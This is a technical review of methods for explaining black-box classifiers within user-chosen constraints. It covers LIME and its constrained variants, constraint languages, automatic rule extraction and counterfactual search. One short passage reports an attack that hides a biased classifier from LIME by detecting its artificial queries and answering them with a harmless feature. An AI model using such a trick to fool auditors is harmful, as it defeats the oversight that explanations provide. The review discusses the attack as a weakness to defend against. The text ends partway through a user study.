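# Explaining black-box classifiers under input constraints chosen by the user: flexibility, guarantees and cost

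## What it means to explain a classifier within a chosen set of inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a class based on a description of the case. It might label a loan application "approve" or "decline", or a census record "earns over $50,000" or "does not". Many classifiers in use are neural networks or collections of hundreds of decision trees, and a person can learn very little about why one application failed by inspecting their stored numbers. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason. Some of their methods take a set of conditions as well as the classifier and the case. These conditions fix which inputs the explanation has to cover. For example, a bank analyst might want to explain decisions only about clients the bank has never phoned. Each condition is a *constraint*, written φ, and the inputs that satisfy all the constraints form the *region*.

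### Querying a black box

A *black-box classifier* is one that an explanation method can only *query*, by supplying an input and reading the output. Sometimes queries are the only option because another company owns the model. A method that needs only queries also has the advantage of working on any classifier, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes this advantage central to the design of its method.

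The same paper argues that a completely faithful explanation of a complex model would often have to be a full description of the model, which nobody could read. So most query-based methods explain a single decision. They first perturb the input, making many altered copies of it, and query the classifier on each copy. They then fit a simple model, such as a short list of weighted features, to the classifier's outputs and present it as the explanation. A simple model that imitates the classifier in this way is called a *surrogate*.

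LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is the standard example. It starts by describing the input x as a row of on/off switches, x′. For a text, each switch is a word that is present or absent; for an image, a patch of similar pixels that is visible or grayed out; for a table, a feature that keeps its value or receives a replacement. LIME turns switches off at random to get a perturbed row z′, converts it back into an ordinary input z, and records the classifier's output f(z), usually a probability. It then chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

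$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared term is the gap between the classifier and the surrogate on one perturbed input. The weight π shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows, at a rate set by the width σ, so nearby inputs count for more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In practice, LIME allows at most K features a nonzero weight. It selects these features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

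In one of the paper's experiments, a LIME explanation revealed a problem that the classifier's accuracy did not show. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one of its decisions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

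LIME is old for the field, but people still build on it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025 and sorted the known complaints into five groups. These include surrogates that do not match the classifier, explanations that change from one run to the next, and perturbed inputs that poorly represent the neighborhood of the case. Constraints address the last complaint most directly.

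### Inputs that cannot occur

Perturbing features independently ignores the relations between them. If no student in the population is married, switching "married" on in a student's record while leaving "student" unchanged produces a record that matches no one in that population. The classifier will still return a label for it, and the surrogate will be fitted to that label.

How often this happens depends heavily on the data and the sampler. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured it on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. Around each of 250 records, Burger generated 5,000 perturbed copies by adding independent Gaussian noise to five numerical features, and 72.86% of the copies broke a physical constraint. Most had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss. When a person has zero of both, symmetric noise pushes each below zero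 half the time, so at least one goes negative in three cases out of four. With noise that preserved the correlations between features, 73.20% of the copies broke a constraint. Resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no violations.

In the same study, LIME's own sampler had a much lower violation rate, only 0.211% of its inputs, but Burger ran this comparison on six different features, which left out capital gain and capital loss, the two that had caused most of the trouble. The physical checks only tested whether single features were within range, such as 0 to 168 working hours a week, so a record that combined "husband" with "never married" would have passed. The low rate is therefore evidence that LIME seldom leaves the legal range of a feature, but it is almost no evidence about how often LIME produces impossible combinations.

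Burger also separates impossible inputs from unusual ones. A detector trained to spot records unlike the real data flagged 35.90% of LIME's perturbed inputs, against 10.10% of held-out real records, but the flagged inputs may be rare without being impossible. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other. Correlated noise failed to prevent negative capital gains, but in a dataset of breast tumors, where mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, it made only 11.7% of perturbed inputs unusual, compared with 66.4% for independent noise.

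The usual objection to nonsensical queries is that the classifier was not trained on such inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes the model's behavior on these inputs as extrapolation, and *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that models often produce invalid outputs for them. An explanation fitted to those outputs may describe how the classifier fails on inputs it will never receive in practice.

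LIME's perturbed inputs also create a security problem, because nearly all of them look artificial and a detector can pick them out. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack, demonstrated by Slack and colleagues in 2020, that uses such a detector to hide a biased classifier. The system applies the biased classifier to real records but bases its decisions on a harmless feature when an input looks artificial, so LIME reports the harmless feature as the reason.

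Burger states that impossible or rare perturbations do not by themselves prove a surrogate inaccurate, and someone testing a classifier's robustness may want strange inputs on purpose. When Burger fitted surrogates to LIME's samples and to resampled real records, the top-ranked feature differed in 90% of cases, and LIME's surrogates matched the classifier less well on real neighbors (a mean squared gap of 0.017 against 0.006). But the two samplers differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show that unrealistic inputs caused these differences.

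One remedy is to train a second model to generate realistic perturbations, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that someone must then verify that model. The alternative is to write a rule defining which inputs are allowed. The rule can also be wrong, but a person can read it and object to it.

### Two kinds of constraint

An *integrity constraint* excludes inputs that cannot occur, while a *user-defined constraint* narrows the region to the cases the user is asking about. *Constraints-based explanations of classifications* (Deutch and Frost, 2019) introduced user-supplied constraints into this kind of explanation and allowed constraints to come from both the structure of the database and the judgment of an expert.

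Their bank example, which Shrotri and colleagues reuse for CLIME, a version of LIME that accepts constraints, shows how the two kinds of constraint work together. The classifier predicts whether a client will open a term deposit. The records include the number of previous contacts with the client, the time since the last one, and its outcome. One integrity constraint requires anyone with an administrative job to have secondary education. Others require the number of previous contacts to be zero exactly when the time since the last contact is undefined, and exactly when the outcome is unknown. Suppose the analyst adds a user-defined constraint, "consider only clients whom the bank has not contacted before". Together with the integrity constraints, it fixes each of the three contact features at a single value. Because these features can't vary within the region, they can't help to explain differences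 between the clients in it.

Integrity constraints and the user's constraints are logically interchangeable, since a method joins them with AND to get one region, but mistakes in them have different effects. If an integrity constraint is missing, the explanation may rest on records that describe nobody, whereas if the user's constraint is missing, the explanation may be accurate but about a population the user did not ask about. A wrong integrity constraint is in a way worse, because it excludes real people without warning. The bank example may include such a mistake in its rule that a student is unmarried and under 35. Many students are married and 35 or older, so the rule can be at most a fact about one bank's records.

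Burger makes a similar distinction for the Adult data, which covers only people over 16 with positive working hours. A fifteen-year-old is a possible input but falls outside the dataset's selection criteria. Whether to exclude such inputs depends on the population the explanation is meant to cover, so the choice looks more like a user-defined constraint than an integrity constraint.

Users tend to change their constraints as they learn more. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for exploring explanations interactively, lets the user add a constraint, look at the result, and retract the constraint before trying another. In one worked example, no input that satisfies the constraint receives the other label. This result is informative as long as the user knows that the constraint caused it.

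### A small example

The student rule is useful for illustration even if it is doubtful as sociology. Suppose a record has three yes/no features: student, married, and under 35. They allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 inputs. The integrity constraint is that a student must be unmarried and under 35, or in symbols

$$\varphi = \text{student} \rightarrow (\neg\text{married} \wedge \text{under 35}).$$

The classifier outputs "yes" exactly when the person is under 35 and unmarried. The decision to explain is the "yes" for an unmarried student under 35. Five of the eight inputs satisfy φ:

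| Student | Married | Under 35 | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes (the decision to explain) |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |

The other three inputs are students who are married, or 35 or older, or both. The classifier's rule doesn't use student status, but the constraint ties student status to both features that the rule does use. A black-box method has φ and can query the classifier for any label in the last column, but it has no access to the rule that generates the labels.

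### Formulas, solvers and hardness

The constraint φ is a *Boolean formula*, which joins true-or-false variables with operators such as AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). A *solution* is an assignment of values that makes the formula true, so the solutions of φ are the inputs in the region. Deciding whether a formula has any solution is called satisfiability, or SAT. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but 50 have about 10¹⁵, and each further variable doubles the number. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given the right evidence. SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and that a fast algorithm for it (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input) would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A problem at least as hard as everything in NP is *NP-hard*. These terms describe the worst case, and many formulas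 are far easier. The student rule splits into two clauses joined by AND, "not a student or not married" and "not a student or under 35". When every clause has at most two variables, a fast algorithm exists, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*; with three variables per clause, the problem is already NP-complete. Programs called *SAT solvers* also do well on many formulas that have no such guarantee. When the search reaches a contradiction, a modern solver adds a clause that rules out the same mistake elsewhere. According to Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, such solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

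Older papers on the cost of explanation sometimes rely on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, under which the worst-case time for three-variable clauses grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved it in October 2026 by proving that an algorithm exists whose running time grows more slowly; the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) even counts the solutions. This changes little for anyone running a solver. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory, and Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that no version of it will ever beat the clause-learning solvers. Whether SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, the P versus NP question,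 was still open when Aaronson (2026) wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* in late November.

### Flexibility, guarantee and cost

Shrotri and colleagues describe balancing flexibility, theoretical rigor and the amount of computation required as the open challenge in constrained explanation. These three criteria are also useful for comparing methods.

*Flexibility* covers both the constraints a user can write and the classifiers a method accepts. A method may allow only ranges on single features, or it may allow linear inequalities or any Boolean formula. It may accept any classifier that can be queried, or only those whose internals can be translated into logic. LIME accepts almost any classifier but has no language for writing constraints.

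A method's *guarantee* can be absent, statistical or proved. LIME has no guarantee. It can measure how well the surrogate fits its own samples, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the fit holds across the whole neighborhood. A statistical guarantee, usually called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, states that an estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1−δ, where the user picks ε and δ. A proved guarantee holds for every input in the region. Marques-Silva, who argues for proofs, cites an explanation of a refused bank loan that fitted an approved application equally well. A proof would rule this out inside the region. How much a proof guarantees therefore also depends on the region it covers. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) considers a variant for black boxes that needs less computation because it checks an explanation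 only against a dataset, but the result is then valid only for the records in that dataset.

*Cost* here includes both computing time and the user's effort. For query-based methods, computing time is mainly the number of queries multiplied by the time each one takes. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, but explaining a single prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes. For methods that reason in logic, the computing time is solver time, which is hard to predict from the size of a formula. The user also has to write the constraints and check that they are true. Benchmark timings don't include this work, and the student rule shows how easily it can go wrong.

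## How constraints are written and where they come from

The constraint language a method accepts limits which regions a user can ask about. Methods range from those that accept only a list of features to those that accept any Boolean formula. A richer language lets the user ask more precise questions but gives them more to specify correctly.

### Naming features without naming values

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method that requires very little from the user. It takes a dataset, the classifier's labels for its records and, optionally, a list of features of interest. For example, a doctor studying a classifier that predicts depression might list exercise and smoking. MUSE returns rules on two levels. Each outer rule describes a group of patients, such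 as smokers who do not exercise, and the inner rules describe how the classifier labels patients in that group.

To build these rules, MUSE starts from combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, such as "aged 50 or over and female". It then searches for a small set of rules that agree with the classifier's labels, cover many records and seldom overlap. MUSE uses the user's list only to discard candidates for outer rules that mention a feature missing from the list. The doctor can therefore choose exercise and smoking as the features that define the groups, but the algorithm sets the boundaries, so the doctor cannot ask about smokers alone. Shrotri and colleagues add that methods of this kind use only existing records, and a narrow region may contain too few to support an explanation. An advantage is that MUSE never queries the classifier on an impossible record unless the dataset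 contains one.

### Boxes and balls

A *box* sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature, such as age between 25 and 40 and balance between 0 and 5,000. A *ball* contains every input within a chosen distance of the case. Both are easy to write, but a box cannot relate one feature to another. For example, the rule that students are unmarried excludes only married students, but any box that excludes them must also exclude either all students or all married people.

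Which inputs a ball contains depends on how distance is measured. For yes/no features and categories, the usual measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of features on which two inputs differ. Shrotri and colleagues write such a ball as a Boolean formula whose solutions are the inputs that differ in at most h features from each of the case's three nearest neighbors. A nearby input can still be impossible, since changing one feature is enough to turn an unmarried student into a married one.

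### Linear inequalities

Deutch and Frost, in *Explaining White-box Classifications to Data Scientists*, write the region around an input x as the set of inputs v that satisfy

$$A_x v \le b,$$

where each row of the matrix and the matching entry of b make up one inequality. The inequalities can depend on x, so a constraint can compare new values with old ones. In one of their examples, x is (2, 3, 6) and the first feature may not rise by more than the second. This gives (v₁ − 2) − (v₂ − 3) ≤ 0, or v₁ − v₂ ≤ −1.

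Linear inequalities suit quantities well. "Monthly repayments are at most a third of monthly income" takes a single inequality, and no box can express it. But linear inequalities handle categories badly, because over real numbers they always define a *convex* region, meaning that if two inputs satisfy them, so does every point on the straight line between. If they allow a client whom the bank has never contacted, whose time since last contact is undefined, and a client whom it has contacted twice, they also allow the client halfway between, with one previous contact and a time that is half undefined. To exclude this client, the user has to require that the variable marking "undefined" equals 0 or 1. With that requirement, linear inequalities can express all the bank rules, but finding a solution becomes an integer programming problem, which is NP-hard in general.

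The table shows the bank rules in both languages. The number of previous contacts is p, from 0 to a maximum M, and a is age in whole years, up to 100. Each of the other letters equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false: n (never contacted, so p = 0), u (time since last contact undefined), o (previous outcome unknown), s (student), m (married), y (under 35), j (administrative job) and e (secondary education).

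| Rule | Boolean formula | Linear inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Never contacted exactly when the time is undefined | $n \leftrightarrow u$ | $1-u \le p \le M(1-u)$ |
| Never contacted exactly when the outcome is unknown | $n \leftrightarrow o$ | $1-o \le p \le M(1-o)$ |
| A student is unmarried and under 35 | $s \rightarrow (\neg m \wedge y)$ | $s+m \le 1$ and $a \le 100-66s$ |
| An administrative job requires secondary education | $j \rightarrow e$ | $j \le e$ |

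When u is 1, both ends of the first inequality are 0, so p must be 0. When u is 0, p can be anything from 1 to M. Similarly, the age limit is 34 for a student and 100 for anyone else. The user has to supply M and the maximum age, which is awkward because a value that is too low excludes real clients without warning.

The Boolean formulas are shorter and need no such limits, but a program can misevaluate them if they are chained. Shrotri and colleagues write the two contact rules as a single chain, n ⇔ u ⇔ o, meaning that all three statements are true or all three are false. A program that evaluates the chain from left to right will wrongly reject an ordinary client with previous contacts, for whom all three statements are false. It evaluates n ⇔ u as true, then compares that result with o, which is false. Writing the rules as two formulas joined by AND avoids the problem.

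Linear inequalities are restrictive for real-valued variables, as Shrotri and colleagues say, but when the variables can only be 0 or 1, they are as expressive as Boolean formulas, because each clause of a formula becomes one inequality. For example, "not a student or not married" becomes (1 − s) + (1 − m) ≥ 1, which is the s + m ≤ 1 in the table.

### Counting words and pixels

For text and images, useful constraints are often limits on counts. Shrotri and colleagues suggest requiring every perturbed text to keep at least k of the original words, and every perturbed image to show at least k *superpixels*, the patches of similar pixels that LIME switches on and off. This keeps nearly empty inputs out of the surrogate's training data.

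With one switch per word, the constraint is a single inequality, z₁ + … + zₙ ≥ k. Written directly as clauses, it is much longer. Keeping at least 10 of 20 words takes 167,960 clauses, one for each group of 11 words, and each clause requires at least one word in its group to be present. Adding variables that keep a running count makes the formula far smaller.

The choice of k determines how much the constraint restricts sampling. With 20 words, there are 1,048,576 combinations of present and absent words. Requiring at least 5 words to be present removes only 0.6% of them, so the constraint would barely affect a method that samples the combinations uniformly. Requiring at least 15 leaves only 2%.

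Deutch and Frost instead limit how much of an image may change. In their example, Google's Inception-v3 network labeled a photograph "meerkat" with 82% confidence, and they looked for small changes that would bring the confidence below 15%. Without constraints, the method changed every pixel slightly, and the result explained nothing. When it could change only 1% of the pixels, most of the changes fell on the animal's head and torso. Limiting the changes to ten superpixels made the result even more focused.

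These limits can be written as linear inequalities, as Deutch and Frost class them, only by adding a 0/1 variable for each pixel or superpixel. Suppose that only one pixel may change. An image that changes only the first pixel is allowed, and so is one that changes only the second, but the average of the two images changes both pixels and breaks the limit. The allowed region is therefore not convex, and linear inequalities on the pixel values alone cannot describe it.

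### Turning raw features into Boolean ones

Words and superpixels can go directly into a Boolean formula because they are already on or off. To include a numeric feature such as age or account balance, the user has to divide it into bins and give each bin a variable. A category such as education needs a variable for each value, along with a constraint that exactly one of them is true. LIME's simpler on/off variables are not enough, because turning off the job variable means only that the person has some job other than the original one. A rule about students can therefore use that variable only if the person in the original record is a student.

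Binning can remove detail that a constraint needs. If the age bins have edges at 30 and 40, a user cannot write "under 35". The closest options are "under 30", which excludes students aged 30 to 34, and "under 40", which includes students aged 35 to 39. Adding an edge at 35 solves this case, but a relation between two quantities is harder to express. If repayments and incomes are both binned, the rule that repayments are at most a third of income becomes a list of forbidden pairs of bins. Some pairs contain both permitted and forbidden records, and the formula has to accept or reject each of these pairs as a whole. For this reason, *ReasonX*, which takes background knowledge as linear constraints over a decision tree, avoids encodings that bin continuous features.

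Translating Boolean inputs back into raw values is also a problem, because the classifier takes an exact age and a bin contains many. CLIME, the constrained version of LIME, picks one of the matching raw values at random, as LIME does, so "under 35" may become 19 one time and 34 the next. If the classifier changes its decision at 25, the same Boolean input can receive either label. A surrogate given only the Boolean input cannot predict which, however well the user has written the constraints. Narrower bins reduce this uncertainty but add variables to the formula.

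### Extracting rules from data

The bank rules came from people who had thought about the data. This takes a lot of work for a wide table. One encoding of the Adult census data, for example, has 65 features, which form 2,080 pairs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts such rules automatically.

The procedure first deletes the column of class labels, so that the rules relate features only to each other. It then treats one value of one feature, say "relationship = husband", as the class to predict, and a *MaxSAT* solver searches for rules that predict it. MaxSAT is a variant of SAT in which a solution must satisfy some clauses and should satisfy as many of the others as possible. The solver can therefore require rules to agree with every record while favouring short ones. Each rule it returns is minimal, with no superfluous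 conditions. After finding all the rules for "husband", the procedure repeats the search for the feature's other values, and then for the other features.

From six simplified Adult records, the method learns that husbands are married, that wives are married, and that a married man is a husband. The last rule can be written as the clause "not married, or not male, or a husband", which also represents "a man who is not a husband is not married" and "a married person who is not a husband is female". In general, a clause with k parts represents k equivalent rules. Yu and colleagues add the clause for each rule they find to the solver, so that it doesn't return the equivalent rules as well. The user can also limit the extraction, for example by running time, number of rules or rule length.

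They tested the method on 24 public datasets. Dividing the numerical features into four, five or six intervals gave 62 versions. Extraction finished within 30 seconds on 59 of them and within 3,000 seconds on the other three. It produced 2,116 rules per dataset on average. To check the rules, the researchers used fivefold cross-validation, in which they learned rules from four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The average accuracy was 99.08%. (The paper defines accuracy as the share of test records that violate a rule, evidently a slip for the share that comply.)

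A record has to satisfy every rule to be in the region, so even a low average failure rate per rule can exclude many real people. If a dataset has 2,116 rules and the average rule fails on 0.92% of new records, a new record breaks about 19 rules on average. The violations may be concentrated in a few unusual records, but the published averages do not show whether they are. Yu and colleagues suggest dropping rules that do badly on validation data, which should help.

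A combination may be missing from the data because it is impossible or only because it is rare. In the six simplified records, everyone with a professional occupation has a master's degree, so the rule "professionals have master's degrees" is consistent with the data even though it is false. A larger dataset would remove this mistake, but rare combinations would still cause others.

### What a false rule does to an explanation

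Yu and colleagues give another small example of the damage. Their classifier predicts an income below $50,000 for an unmarried man whose relationship is not "husband", and at least $50,000 for everyone else. It therefore predicts the lower income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". The feature values separated, male and not in family together guarantee this prediction.

If we add the constraint that every man who is not in a family is separated, marital status becomes redundant and the explanation shrinks to "male and not in family". If the constraint is false, the shorter explanation may be false too. A married man who lives apart from his wife might also be "not in family", and the classifier predicts the higher income for him. A man who has never married and lives alone also breaks the constraint, but the classifier predicts the lower income for him, as the explanation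 implies. So a false constraint makes this kind of explanation wrong only if the classifier would give a different label to some of the people the constraint excludes. The explanation doesn't show whether any such people exist.

Yu and colleagues list the rules on which an explanation depends, so that the user can read them and reject the explanation if one looks wrong. Their procedure first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it does not, the procedure goes through the rules one by one and discards each one that isn't needed for the explanation to hold. Most of the remaining rules are short enough to read. On the Adult dataset, more than 95% of the rules that mattered had at most five parts, though on a dataset about reoffending more than a quarter had more than five. Each check requires a solver to reason about the classifier's internal structure, however, so a user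 who can only query the classifier cannot run this procedure.

### Regions that an algorithm chooses

Rule extraction supplies integrity constraints, but the user still chooses the question. Several methods from 2026 also select the region, each by its own criterion.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions in which different explanation methods agree. Suppose a model's output contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ no effect, while a method that includes the whole interaction gives it a large one. Splitting the inputs by x₂ removes the disagreement, since both methods then give 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other. GRANITE tries many splits, keeps the one that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats this within each region. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would contain too few records,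 and then undoes splits that achieved little.

In tests on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals (a number, not a class), one level of splits left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement. Three levels, which allow up to eight regions, left 2% to 16%. The splits made sense. In one test, they separated working days from other days, when people ride at different hours. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly, and that a gradual change may require many regions. Agreement is also a limited goal, because the user may want to know about a different region from the one where two methods agree.

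Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, search for a region A that matches a type of output B, such as "a probability of at least 0.8". Inputs inside A should produce B, and inputs outside should not. The score of a region is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{output in } B \mid \text{input in } A)\times P(\text{output not in } B \mid \text{input not in } A).$$

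The second factor penalizes regions that are too small. Suppose a classifier approves half of all applicants, and A contains a fifth of the approved applicants and nobody else. The first factor is then 1. But the applicants outside A include the remaining approved ones (40% of all applicants) and all the rejected ones (50%), so the second factor and the score are both 50/90, or about 0.56.

Choosing a shape for A also means choosing a constraint language. Chen and colleagues compared linear boundaries, boxes, spheres, quadratic surfaces and boundaries drawn by a small neural network. They chose quadratic surfaces, which, unlike a box, can follow a tilted ellipse. Their regions scored from 0.750 to 0.988 on four datasets, ahead of all 17 competing methods. But quadratic surfaces are hard to read. With 20 features, a surface has 231 coefficients before the method removes any features, and few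 users could check such a constraint the way they would check the student rule. The method also assumes a differentiable model, so query access is not enough.

Long texts provide a more practical reason to let an algorithm choose the constraint. On a 6,000-word contract, LIME has to spread its queries over thousands of words, and each query to a large language model costs money. *Focus-LIME*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses a cheaper model to decide which words should vary. It applies LIME to the cheaper model to score the paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, divides them into sentences and scores those. Once the selection is small enough, it switches the selected words on and off at random, keeps the rest of the contract fixed, and queries the expensive model. In Boolean terms, the constraint sets the switch of every other word to "on".

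Liu and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words. On legal contracts, with GPT-4o as the expensive model, the average drop was 0.481 for Focus-LIME and zero for ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples. Having GPT-4o make the selection raised the drop only to 0.489, so the cheap model was an adequate guide in this test. It may be a poor guide when the expensive model relies on a paragraph that the cheap one scored low, because Focus-LIME never varies the words in that paragraph and so cannot give them any weight.

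## Finding the nearest permitted input that changes the decision

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what change would have led to approval. One possible answer is a *counterfactual*, a specific input close to the original that the classifier labels differently. (A contrastive explanation, a related idea from logic, names the features that would have to change but not their new values.) Without constraints, the closest counterfactual may be useless, for example because it describes the same applicant ten years younger.

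### What "nearest" means

Deutch and Frost define the task in terms of confidence. Let M(v, l) be the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that input v has label l, and let C_x be the region of permitted alternatives to the original input x. The task is to find the input v that solves

$$\min_{v\in C_x}\ \lVert v-x\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad M(v,l)\ge\beta.$$

The user chooses the threshold β. With two labels, any value above 0.5 changes the decision. A higher threshold requires an input that the classifier labels more confidently, and such an input may be farther away. To find what would undermine a label, the user reverses the condition to M(v, l) ≤ β and picks a low β.

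In a small example, a bank scores applicants on two yes/no features, income and debt. The score is 0.5 + income/2 − debt/2, and the bank approves only at a score of 1. An applicant with both an income and a debt scores 0.5. Clearing the debt raises the score to 1. Setting income to 2 would also raise it to 1, but that value is meaningless for a yes/no feature, and the constraint that both features equal 0 or 1 excludes it.

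The answer also depends on the measure of distance. Deutch and Frost use Euclidean distance. Other methods divide each feature's change by that feature's range, so that years and dollars become comparable. They then measure distance as the number of features changed, the total change or the largest single change. Minimizing the number of features changed favors one large change over two small ones, while minimizing the largest single change favors many small adjustments.

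### Why the search is hard

Deutch and Frost prove that the problem is NP-hard for random forests and neural networks, even when every input is permitted. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, and its confidence in a label is roughly the share of trees that choose it. The proof is by reduction from SAT. One such reduction for forests takes a formula made of clauses joined by AND and builds a small tree for each clause that outputs "yes" exactly when the clause is true. The trees all output "yes" only when the input satisfies the formula, so finding an input on which the forest is 100% confident in "yes" also solves the formula. Finding any qualifying input is therefore hard, regardless of its distance from the original input.

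Constraints can themselves make the search hard. If an arbitrary Boolean formula defines the permitted region, finding even one permitted input is a SAT problem, however simple the classifier. But if the constraints leave only a dozen inputs, a program can query the classifier on all of them and pick the nearest one with the other label, which gives an exact result for any black box.

The problem is also manageable for a single decision tree. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, so a program can find the nearest point in each box and compare them. The search stays fast under linear constraints on real-valued features, but it can become hard if some features must be whole numbers.

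### Perturb and project

For larger models, Deutch and Frost alternate between two steps. The *perturb* step ignores the constraints and makes a change to the input that should raise the model's confidence in the wanted label. The *project* step then replaces the result with the closest point in the region. The steps repeat until the confidence reaches β.

The perturb step depends on the type of model. For a linear score with weights c₁, …, c_d, the smallest change that raises the score from α to β adds

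$$\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\sum_i c_i^2}\,c_j$$

to each feature j. With weights 3 and 4, for example, raising the score by 5 takes changes of 0.6 and 0.8. For a neural network, the step computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and moves every feature slightly in proportion to it. The moves have to be small because the gradient of a network changes quickly from one input to the next.

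For a decision tree, the step visits each leaf that has the wanted label and climbs from there to the root. It changes a feature only when the original value fails a test, and by no more than the test requires. This gives the nearest input for each leaf. For a forest, the step collects one candidate from every tree, runs each candidate through the whole forest and keeps the one with the most votes for the wanted label. In one example with three trees, the input is [7, 2, 2] and the wanted label is 2. The candidate [5, 2, 2] gets two votes, and a second round changes it to [5, 4, 2], which gets all three. The forest search is greedy, so its result may not be the nearest input.

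The project step depends only on the constraints. For linear inequalities, it minimizes a squared distance subject to A_x v ≤ b, which is a *quadratic program*. The region is convex, so it has exactly one closest point, which algorithms can find in polynomial time. A limit on the number of changed features is not convex, but on its own its projection is even simpler, since it keeps the largest changes and undoes the rest.

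The two steps can work against each other. In Deutch and Frost's main example, a tree gives the input [2, 3, 6] the label 0, and the user wants the label 2. As in the earlier example of a linear constraint, the first feature may not rise by more than the second. Three leaves have the label 2, and each gives one candidate:

| Candidate | Distance from [2, 3, 6] | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|
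| [4, 3, 6] | 2.00 | no |
| [4, 5, 6] | 2.83 | yes |
| [2, 6, 6] | 3.00 | yes |

The perturb step selects [4, 3, 6] because it is the nearest. Projection moves this to [3, 4, 6], which meets the constraint but no longer has the label 2, so the loop has to run again. No input in the leaf that contains [4, 3, 6] can meet the constraint, because the leaf requires the first feature to be at least 4 and the second to be at most 4, while the constraint requires the second to exceed the first by at least 1.

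Sometimes the loop never finishes. Suppose the input has one feature, whose value is 5 and may only decrease. The tree gives the wanted label at 6 or above and at 1 or below. The perturb step moves the value to 6, the projection step returns it to 5, and the two steps repeat forever, even though 1 is a valid answer.

Deutch and Frost therefore combine the two steps for trees. For each leaf with the wanted label, they solve one quadratic program that includes the tests on the path to the leaf and the user's constraints. In the main example, this gives [4, 5, 6] in the first round. It would also solve the one-feature example, because the program for the leaf at 6 or above has no solution and the other leaf gives 1. In a forest, the combined step keeps every candidate inside the region, but there may still be no candidate that enough trees give the wanted label. They leave open how to combine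 the steps for a neural network, where the gradient describes the effect of each feature separately but the combined step requires the effect of changing several at once.

The method always needs access to the model's internals, because it reads thresholds from trees and gradients from networks. Querying the model instead works poorly, especially for a forest. A forest's output is constant between thresholds, so a small change to an input usually leaves the output the same and doesn't show which direction to search.

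### How well the loop works

To test the forest version, Deutch and Frost trained 50 trees on synthetic data with five features and allowed changes to at most two of them. They tried to correct 300 misclassified cases, with a limit of 30 rounds for each. At a confidence threshold of 85%, where the gap was largest, the combined step solved 72% of the cases and separate steps solved 40%. When both versions found an answer, it was the same one in all but two cases, so combining the steps helps the search succeed more often but hardly brings its answers closer to the original input.

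With so few features, brute force could also find the true nearest input. At high thresholds, the combined step's answers were very close to it. At low thresholds they were farther off, because many more inputs qualify and a greedy search can easily miss the nearest. These comparisons cover only the cases that the algorithm solved. For the image network Inception-v3, where no optimum was available, the share of solved cases fell to 55% at a threshold of 95%.

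They also ran a user study with 30 photographs that Inception-v3 had labeled correctly. For each photograph, between 8 and 15 data scientists rated four explanations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good") without knowing which method had produced each one. One explanation came from LIME. The other three came from Deutch and Frost's algorithm, run once without constraints, once with changes limited to 0.1% of the pixels, and once with changes limited to ten superpixels.

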